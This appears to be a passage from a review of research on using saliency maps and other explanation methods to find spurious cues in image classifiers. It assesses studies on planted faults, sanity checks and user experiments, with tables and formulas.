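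In one study of microscope images of tissue, researchers both found a fault in a classifier and repaired it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on 2,116 breast tissue images, each 200 pixels square and labelled "cancer" or "healthy" based only on the cell at its centre. The network learned to concentrate on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere when the researchers applied it to larger pieces of tissue. The labelling bias was real, but the researchers strengthened its effect by leaving out the random shifts that developers normally apply to training images.

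They averaged the maps over the whole test set and found the same concentration at the centre, so the pattern was not limited to a few striking pictures. They then trained a second network on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels, so that the labelled cell was not always in the middle. Its maps were more evenly spread, and the AUC improved by 5%. The paper computes the AUC from the maps, by checking whether they give high values to cells that a pathologist has marked as cancer, so the improvement is probably in locating cancer cells rather than in diagnosing patients.

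Hägele and colleagues also found a fault they had not looked for. A pathologist had marked 3,961 cells in five pieces of tissue from skin melanomas. In two of the five, the maps gave small positive values to immune cells that had moved into the tumour, as if these were evidence of cancer. A developer without medical training might have seen bright cells inside a tumour and concluded that the classifier was working correctly.

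### Models trained without class labels

PubMedCLIP is one of many models that learn general image features without class labels. Other developers then build classifiers on these features, and a fault in the original model can spread to all of those classifiers. PubMedCLIP is based on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with the text that came with them. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that CLIP learns to give a lot of weight to text printed in the pictures because it is useful for this matching task.

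They found this in photographs of garbage trucks, where a logo printed in the corner made CLIP's representations of two pictures similar. To test it, they added the logo to every photograph in a task with eight kinds of truck, so that it no longer gave information about the class. They also tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching different crops of the same picture. For fish photographs, the maps of all these models highlighted the people holding or surrounding the fish. To check this, the researchers tested only on pictures with people in them and balanced the classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on each model.

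| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is more convincing than the fish result because the researchers changed only the logo, and the accuracy of the other models barely changed. The fish test uses a different selection of photographs, which may be harder for other reasons, and the network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points on it. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, so a good part of its loss probably comes from its reliance on people in the photographs.

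To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues took an early layer and removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. This restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Every classifier built on the repaired model would benefit, whereas retraining one truck classifier would help only with trucks. But the repaired model would probably be worse at tasks that depend on printed text, such as telling one brand of medicine from another.

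Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a fault that an ordinary importance map could not identify, in a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compares a new picture with pictures of flawless products and raises the alarm if the difference is large. Its maps highlighted the actual defects, but also gave some weight to irrelevant pixels across the background. To find out why, they broke down the score by level of detail as well as by position. Most of the unexplained weight came from very fine detail, at the scale of single pixels.

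They then replaced the program that shrank the photographs with one that smooths them properly. This improved the pictures, but the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, because the fine detail it depended on had gone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Slightly blurring the detector's input solved the problem, raising the score to 0.94 on the original pictures and 0.93 on the smoothed ones.

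The paper presents itself as the first to find that such faults are widespread in models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every anomaly detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Searching when nobody can inspect every map

A developer can look carefully at a few dozen maps, but large collections have more than a million images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated the sorting with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image in a class and groups similar maps with a clustering algorithm. A person then only has to look at a few examples from each group.

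SpRAy produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the source tag, one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy presumably separated these because the tag's position relative to the frame was different. If so, it might scatter maps over many groups when a cue's position varies from picture to picture, as with a logo on a shirt.

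SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that had seemed sound in the horse comparison. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' program had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the predictions. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Developers who stop after finding one fault, or after a manual inspection that finds none, may therefore leave faults in place.

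Clustering has to be repeated for each classifier. Singla and colleagues instead built a reusable collection, Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the relevant and irrelevant parts of more than a million photographs. It covers all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers. They began with a network trained to resist images altered to fool it, since its features are easier for people to recognise, and picked the five features that best predicted each class. For each of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, five crowd workers looked at pictures and heatmaps and judged whether the feature was part of the object, a separate object or the background.

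By majority vote, 4,370 class-feature pairs were "core", meaning the feature was part of the object, and 630 were spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another, as a mountain is for "valley" and "ski". The researchers then asked workers whether each feature's heatmaps marked the same thing across a larger set of pictures. Workers said they did for 96.5% of the core pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the labels are less reliable for spurious features, which matter most when looking for faults.

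To test other classifiers, Singla and colleagues added random noise either around the object or on it. Core accuracy, $a_C$, is a classifier's accuracy when the noise is around the object, and spurious accuracy, $a_S$, is its accuracy when the noise is on the object. Some classifiers tolerate noise better than others wherever it is, so the researchers divided the gap between the two by the largest gap possible at that level of tolerance:

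$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}.$$

A classifier with a core accuracy of 52% and a spurious accuracy of 12%, for instance, has a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of 0.40/0.64, or about 0.62. A higher value means that the classifier relies more on the object. Among 42 existing models, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, and the transformer versions of CLIP scored lowest. Two networks whose ordinary accuracy differed by only 0.37 percentage points were 9.23 points apart in core accuracy. These comparisons cover a huge number of images, but noise is a crude edit. It can show that a classifier uses something outside the object, but it can't identify what the classifier uses.

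Another approach is to make the classifier itself easier to search. The last layer of a typical deep network computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, and in the ImageNet network that Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied, there were 2,048 features. They replaced this layer with one whose training included a penalty on the weights $\beta$,

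$$\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The second part pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only 20 to 30 features per class remained, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Crowd workers then looked at pictures from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, and described what the pictures had in common. They named a chain-link fence as a spurious sign of "ballplayer" and water as a spurious sign of "snorkel". Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into other photographs, which consistently changed the simplified classifier's prediction to the expected class. The same edits changed the original network's prediction only some of the time. A developer who inspects the simplified classifier should therefore release that version,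 or repeat the edits on the original.

Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, tried to reduce the human work further. For each class, they trained a small extra model to predict the classifier's errors and used it to map the features that go with reliable predictions. Their program flags a correctly classified picture if this map differs greatly from the Grad-CAM map. It flagged tennis courts for the class "racquet" and railway tracks for "train". But it flagged 35 to 40% of the test pictures, and nobody reviewed how many of these were real faults. Dammu and Shah note that their method may mistake a cue for a reliable feature if nearly every picture of a class contains it, so it might miss the snow if every wolf in the collection stood in snow.

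### From explanations to repairs

The best evidence that ordinary people can use explanations to repair a classifier comes from text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two experiments with their classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. The cleaned version did worse than the original on held-out posts but better on new web pages.

In one experiment, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from two classifiers and chose which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations appeared side by side and showed up to six important words for each of six posts. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes words one at a time, and the researchers chose the posts either at random or by a procedure called submodular pick. Workers were good at finding the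 better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and submodular pick.

The researchers, however, compared the workers' choices only with the choice that held-out accuracy would suggest. That is a fair comparison with common practice, but because every worker saw explanations, the experiment cannot show how much better they did than people who saw only the posts and the predictions.

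Submodular pick tries to show people as many of the classifier's important words as possible in a few posts. If $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of post $i$, the word's overall importance is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The value of a set of posts $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\big]\,I_j .$$

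The procedure keeps adding the post that increases this value most. Finding the best possible set would take too long, but this shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best value.

In a second experiment, crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at explanations of ten posts, with up to ten words per post, and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted these words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. None of the workers knew about the web pages used to measure the outcome.

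Average accuracy on the web pages rose after just under 11 minutes of work for each final classifier. It rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when the researchers chose them at random. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these. But again there was no group without explanations, and people might also have improved the classifier by crossing out odd words in a plain list of the most frequent ones.

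Removing a feature is harder with images than with text. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every post, so one deletion removes it everywhere, but a patch of snow is a different superpixel in every photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues left matching superpixels across images to future work.

Singla and colleagues got around this with their marked photographs. They retrained a network while adding noise outside the object in randomly chosen batches of pictures. They also penalised the network for having large gradients there:

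$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}}=\big\lVert(1-c)\odot\nabla_x\,\ell\big\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\ell$ is the usual training error. In effect, this penalises the network if a gradient map would be bright in the background. Core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and ordinary accuracy from 74.4% to 75.0%, averaged over four runs. However, the researchers measured core accuracy with the same kind of noise that they had used in training, on photographs from the same collection. The network may partly have learned to cope with noisy backgrounds, and only photographs from another source could show whether it would also cope with a wolf on grass.

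## How often maps miss planted faults or report absent ones

The discovery of the horse tag shows that maps can lead people to a real fault, but not how often they do. To calculate a detection rate, we would need to know how many faulty classifiers developers inspected without noticing the fault, and those cases are rarely published because nobody knows about them. We would also need to know how many sound classifiers had maps that looked suspicious.

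Suppose developers inspect the maps of 100 classifiers, of which 20 have a fault (the numbers are invented). They suspect a fault in 15 of the faulty classifiers and 40 of the sound ones. They therefore detect 75% of the faulty classifiers, but only 15 of their 55 suspicions, or 27%, are correct. A paper could accurately describe three of the 15 successes without giving readers either percentage.

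Experimenters can measure both rates by planting faults. They train some classifiers on images that tie a spurious cue to one class and others on images without the cue, then edit test images to confirm which classifiers use it.

### Scrambling the network's weights

Some maps hardly depend on the classifier at all, which researchers can show without planting a fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. Each step destroyed more of what the network had learned, so a map that barely changes throughout cannot be showing anything the network learned, including a fault.

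Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, did not. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation, but sets negative values to zero along the way. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any network or training data. An edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird whatever the network predicted, so a crisp outline can seem to explain the prediction "bird" without doing so.

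The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. For an image $x$ and a baseline image $\bar x$, usually black, this method computes

$$M(x)=(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients multiplies an integral by the picture minus a baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero and bright pixels can get large values, whatever the network's weights are. A viewer could still make out the bird after several stages of scrambling the weights, but the signs of the values changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. When the researchers ignored the signs, the maps were still similar by this measure, so a developer who displays only absolute values could miss the change.

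In another version of the test, the researchers trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. The researchers thought an analyst might also accept the Integrated Gradients map as genuine.

Passing the weight-scrambling test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer, and found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That goes too far, because a method that always marked the wrong region would also pass if it marked a different region once the weights were random.

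Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. When a picture has a single prominent object, the maps of a trained network and a scrambled one may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

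### Results for four types of fault

Classifiers can have faults other than learning a spurious cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four types of fault and compared 15 attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and maps, then said whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

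| Fault | What the maps looked like | Median rating with gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4, 4, 3 |
| Background tied to the class | Emphasis on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Much the same as with correct labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Weights accidentally reset | Unchanged for several methods when the upper layers were reset | Rejected because of the predictions |
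| Images unlike the training images | Sometimes much the same as from a suitable classifier | Rejected because of the predictions |

For the background fault, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. To check the maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. It compares small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same place in the two pictures and averages the results:

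$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1.

Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored higher, between 0.78 and 0.98, against an ideal map that accounted for how a map of the background alone would look. So most methods marked the background, although the test did not include maps from a sound classifier for the same pictures.

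Maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers compared the map of a mislabelled training image with the map of the same image from a network that had learned its correct label, and the two were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. When they reset the network's weights, they confirmed the 2018 result for Guided Backpropagation and found the same problem in some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that first drew attention to the horse tag. The tag finding still holds because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting out and pasting in the tag.

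The testers rejected three of the faulty classifiers mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map. They were less sure about the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Most said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it. Since every tester saw maps, the study cannot show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

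### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

A developer looking for an unknown fault has a harder task than a researcher who knows where the fault is. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a knee arthritis classifier without being told that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They wanted to know whether maps would help her discover this.

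They trained classifiers to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each faulty classifier, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a slight blurring of the background. In the hand X-rays, the cue always went with the class "pre-puberty".

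To check that a classifier $f$ had learned to rely on cue $c$ for class $j$, they took images without the cue that the classifier assigned to other classes, and added the cue. The spurious score is the share that then changed to class $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big].$$

If 180 of 200 such X-rays changed to "pre-puberty" when the tag was added, the score would be 0.90. The researchers called a classifier faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

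They then used SSIM to compare maps in four ways:

- **Known cue:** the faulty classifier's map of an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the faulty classifier's map of an image without the cue, against a sound classifier's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the fault leaves no visible trace.
- **False alarm, between classifiers:** the sound classifier's map of an image with the cue, against the faulty classifier's map of that image. A high score is bad.
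- **False alarm, against the cue:** the sound classifier's map of an image with the cue, against the ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is bad here too, because this classifier does not rely on the cue.

The results for the tag were as follows.

| Task | Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm, between classifiers | False alarm, against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
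| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
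| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

By the known-cue scores alone, the maps did fairly well. Guided Backpropagation scored highest, but it also scored highest on the other measures, where a high score is bad. This is what one would expect from a method whose maps depend more on the picture than on the classifier.

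The maps did much worse on the blurred background. Known-cue scores were 0.13 to 0.35, so a developer who already suspected the blur could not have relied on a map to confirm it. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. It is still plausible that maps are poor at revealing blur, because a map marks places and a blurred background occupies the same place as a sharp one.

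### Maps that mark a tag the classifier does not use

False alarms are the most worrying result for a developer. The maps of sound classifiers scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag, although adding the tag almost never changed these classifiers' predictions to the class in question. For dogs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely for sound classifiers (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71).

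The known-cue score and the false-alarm score against the cue use the same images and the same ideal map, so subtracting the second from the first shows how well a method separates the two kinds of classifier. The difference averages 0.08 over the table's 12 rows and is largest for Integrated Gradients on hand X-rays, at 0.21. A developer who sees a bright tag in a map therefore learns little about whether the classifier depends on the tag.

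The false-alarm scores call for some caution because SSIM gives a high score to windows that are dark in both pictures, and an ideal map of a small tag is dark nearly everywhere. If 90% of the windows were black in both pictures and the rest had nothing in common, the average would still be 0.90. The scores therefore don't measure how bright the tag was in the map, yet Adebayo and colleagues rely on them to conclude that the methods seem to mark it.

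The other reason is that a sound classifier may use the tag a little. With a spurious score just below 0.1, the tag would still change almost one prediction in ten, and it could shift many class scores without changing the prediction. Some of the brightness on the map may therefore reflect the tag's real influence. But the map gives the developer no threshold at which a small influence becomes a fault. Pasting the tag into other images and counting the changed predictions measures the influence directly.

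### What 200 people decided

To study how people use the maps, the researchers recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious cues. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the predictions. The study also tested two explanations that are not importance maps, TCAV and influence ranking. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as "tag". Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports statistical significance.

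| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without explanations, whether or not they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues call this a failure because people did not reject the classifier. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided person may well let a faulty classifier go into use. By this standard, only warned participants using TCAV succeeded, with a median rating of 2.

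Müller counts the same result as a benefit because people were less willing to recommend a faulty classifier when they had maps than when they didn't. She mentions the researchers' objection that people did not fully reject the classifier, but still concludes that maps are valuable for detecting bias.

Müller's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to give developers maps at all, but the researchers' standard is better for deciding whether reviewing maps is enough to approve a classifier for a hospital. The maps did not meet that standard. Müller reads the 2020 study the same way, but its evidence for a benefit is weaker because no group worked without maps.

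Unlike the husky-and-wolf experiment, this one also had people rate a classifier without the fault, and their ratings support Müller's reading. People with SmoothGrad maps gave the fault-free classifier a median of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3. Among people who saw only predictions, those who had not been warned gave both classifiers a median of 4, and those who had been warned preferred the faulty one. The maps thus helped people tell the classifiers apart, though their median ratings differed by only one point.

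The significance tests do not fit the paper's title very well. For the faulty classifier, SmoothGrad maps had a significant effect only among people who had not been warned, the group for whom the title suggests explanations may be ineffective. Medians on a five-point scale can also hide differences. Unwarned participants gave the sound classifier a median of 4 both with SmoothGrad maps and without explanations, yet the paper marks the SmoothGrad result as significant.

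False alarms can still be a problem for people. Müller cites a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues in which maps helped participants establish that a classifier relied on an artefact, but helped less in establishing that it did not.

### Does the unknown-cue measure need a baseline?

The paper's claim about unknown cues rests partly on the user study and partly on the SSIM scores, which are hard to interpret. By the paper's rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity. Except for Guided Backpropagation, the unknown-cue scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42. Taken literally, these scores suggest that the fault affected the maps, since those of faulty and sound classifiers looked rather different even on images without the tag.

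To know whether the fault changed the maps, we would need the similarity between maps from two sound classifiers. Networks that start from different random weights learn somewhat different features, so their maps may differ even without a fault. If two sound classifiers also scored about 0.37, the same score between a sound and a faulty classifier would be no evidence that the fault changed the maps. If they scored 0.80, the fault would have changed the maps considerably. The researchers trained five classifiers of each kind from different random starts, so they could have made this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

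Even a large difference might not help the engineer with the knee X-rays. She has one classifier and no sound version to compare it with, so she would have to tell from its maps alone that something was wrong. If none of the X-rays she looks at has a tag, no map can highlight one.

But a cue can be unknown to the developer and still be present in the images. Nobody suspected the source tag on the horse photographs, yet about a fifth of them had it. If a share $p$ of the images contains the cue, the chance of finding at least one such image among $n$ random images is

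$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each image has probability $p$ of containing the cue, the chance that a developer sees it at least once in ten images is 89% for $p=0.2$ but only about 10% for $p=0.01$. The unknown-cue measure is for developers who have seen no image with the cue, so it is too pessimistic about common visible cues such as snow.

### Training a detector to recognise faulty classifiers

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the similarity measure with a test that has a clear baseline. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers from different starting weights. They then used maps from 70 classifiers of each kind to train a second network, the detector, to predict from a single map whether the classifier behind it was faulty. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60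 classifiers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The idea comes from information theory. The detector's average error, in bits, is

$$\ell=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(X_{\text{faulty}},X_{\text{sound}})+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y|x\,\|\,f_\theta(x))\big].$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if faulty and sound classifiers produce the same distribution of maps, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The last term measures how far the detector falls short of the best possible one. This gap was often too large to ignore, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

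This largely supplies the missing baseline. The detector receives many sound classifiers with different starting weights, so it cannot succeed just by detecting that two networks differ. It has to find a difference that separates faulty classifiers from sound ones and also holds for new classifiers.

The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients maps. The second score column covers only images without the cue, from classes that were never tied to it.

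| Collection | Cue | Score, all images | Score, other classes without the cue | Unknown-cue SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 0.877 |
| | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.880 |
| | Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.828 |
| | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.810 |
| | Noise | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.846 |

For 3dshapes, the detector identified faulty classifiers almost perfectly, even from maps of pictures unrelated to the fault. Those maps had SSIM scores above 0.8, which would normally suggest that the fault was invisible, and Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of it either. A map can therefore contain information about a fault that people cannot use.

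They also tested the SSIM measure on artificial maps. For an unknown cue, maps of pure noise scored 0.996, and ideal maps that marked exactly the right places scored 0.991. The detector separated the two clearly, with an accuracy of 0.512 for the noise and 0.823 for the ideal maps. This counts against using SSIM here, but it does not mean that the scores in the X-ray study were meaningless, since two pictures of random noise scored below 0.00023 there. Different brightness scales may explain why the noise scores differ so much between the studies, because the constants in the SSIM formula push the score towards 1 when both maps are very faint.

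The detector's success doesn't show that maps can reveal an unknown fault. To train it, the researchers needed 70 classifiers that they knew had the fault, and a developer with those would already know what to look for. A better test would be to train the detector on classifiers that rely on a square and check whether it recognises ones that rely on a stripe. The faulty classifiers had also learned from different pictures than the sound ones, so the detector may have picked up other effects of that difference. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained a third group of classifiers on pictures with the cue spread evenly over all classes, so that it gave no information about the label.

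### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers have continued to use planted faults to choose between attribution methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed the 2020 design to build a classifier with a known spurious correlation, then used it to check new faithfulness tests. A smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients did better than the original on both the new tests and SSIM. This agreement is some evidence for the new tests, but only for a cue that the researchers already knew.

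*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which is about text classifiers, warns that results from such evaluations might not carry over to the real world. It proposes a shared collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models. One reason for concern is that the 2022 study's thresholds limited it to classifiers that almost always or almost never followed the cue. A classifier with a spurious score of 0.4 belonged to neither group, although it could do harm in a hospital. Natural faults may often be partial in this way. The horse classifier, for example, relied on a tag that was missing from four-fifths of the horse photographs.

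## Whether maps help people predict the classifier

Predicting a classifier's output on new images tests a more general understanding than finding one planted fault. If maps help people understand a classifier, those who have studied its maps should predict better than those who have studied the same images without maps.

### Prediction as a test of understanding

In the usual version of this test, participants first look at images with the classifier's predictions, and one group also sees maps. Everyone then gets new images without the predictions and guesses which class the classifier chose. A guess counts as right if it matches the classifier's output, even when the classifier is wrong.

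In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues turn the result into a score for an attribution method. If $f$ is the classifier, $\psi^{(K)}$ a person who has studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}$ a person who has studied the same images without them, the score is

$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\Pr\big[\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big]}{\Pr\big[\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big]}.$$

A value above 1 means that the maps helped.

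If a classifier is 90% accurate on photographs of familiar animals, people can predict its output 90% of the time by naming the animal, without understanding the classifier at all. Colin and colleagues therefore showed as many wrong predictions as right ones, so that naming the animal would be right only half the time. They also hid the maps during the test, because a map can give the prediction away. For example, if the predicted class were printed on the map, people could score perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

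People may find a map convincing merely because it marks what they would have looked at themselves, so asking them whether they understand the classifier is easier than testing their predictions but can mislead. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated classifier's decisions from heatmaps that varied in correctness. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and outside an experiment users seldom know whether theirs are. Prediction is an imperfect measure too, since some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

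### Naming features without predicting the output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a deep network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training set. The network had recognised the animal in six, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw maps of these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

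People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1% ($p=0.045$), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, more than either group did on average.

The paper's results section gives success rates for all participants by type of photograph, and its conclusion gives slightly different rates. The rates in the conclusion very probably describe only the 32 people who saw maps, because they correspond to whole numbers of answers from a group of that size. If so, subtracting that group's correct answers from the totals gives the rates for the other 32.

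| What the network did | Photographs | Right with maps | Right without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 43.8% | 29.7% |
| Reported an absent animal | 4 | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| All | 14 | 60.7% | 55.1% |

On this reading, nearly all of the benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong. General suspicion of the network would not explain this, since it would have made people with maps do worse on the photographs it got right. But there were only four photographs of each kind, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support comparisons between the kinds. Even with maps, people predicted the network's mistakes less accurately than a coin toss would have, because they expected it to be right far more often than it was.

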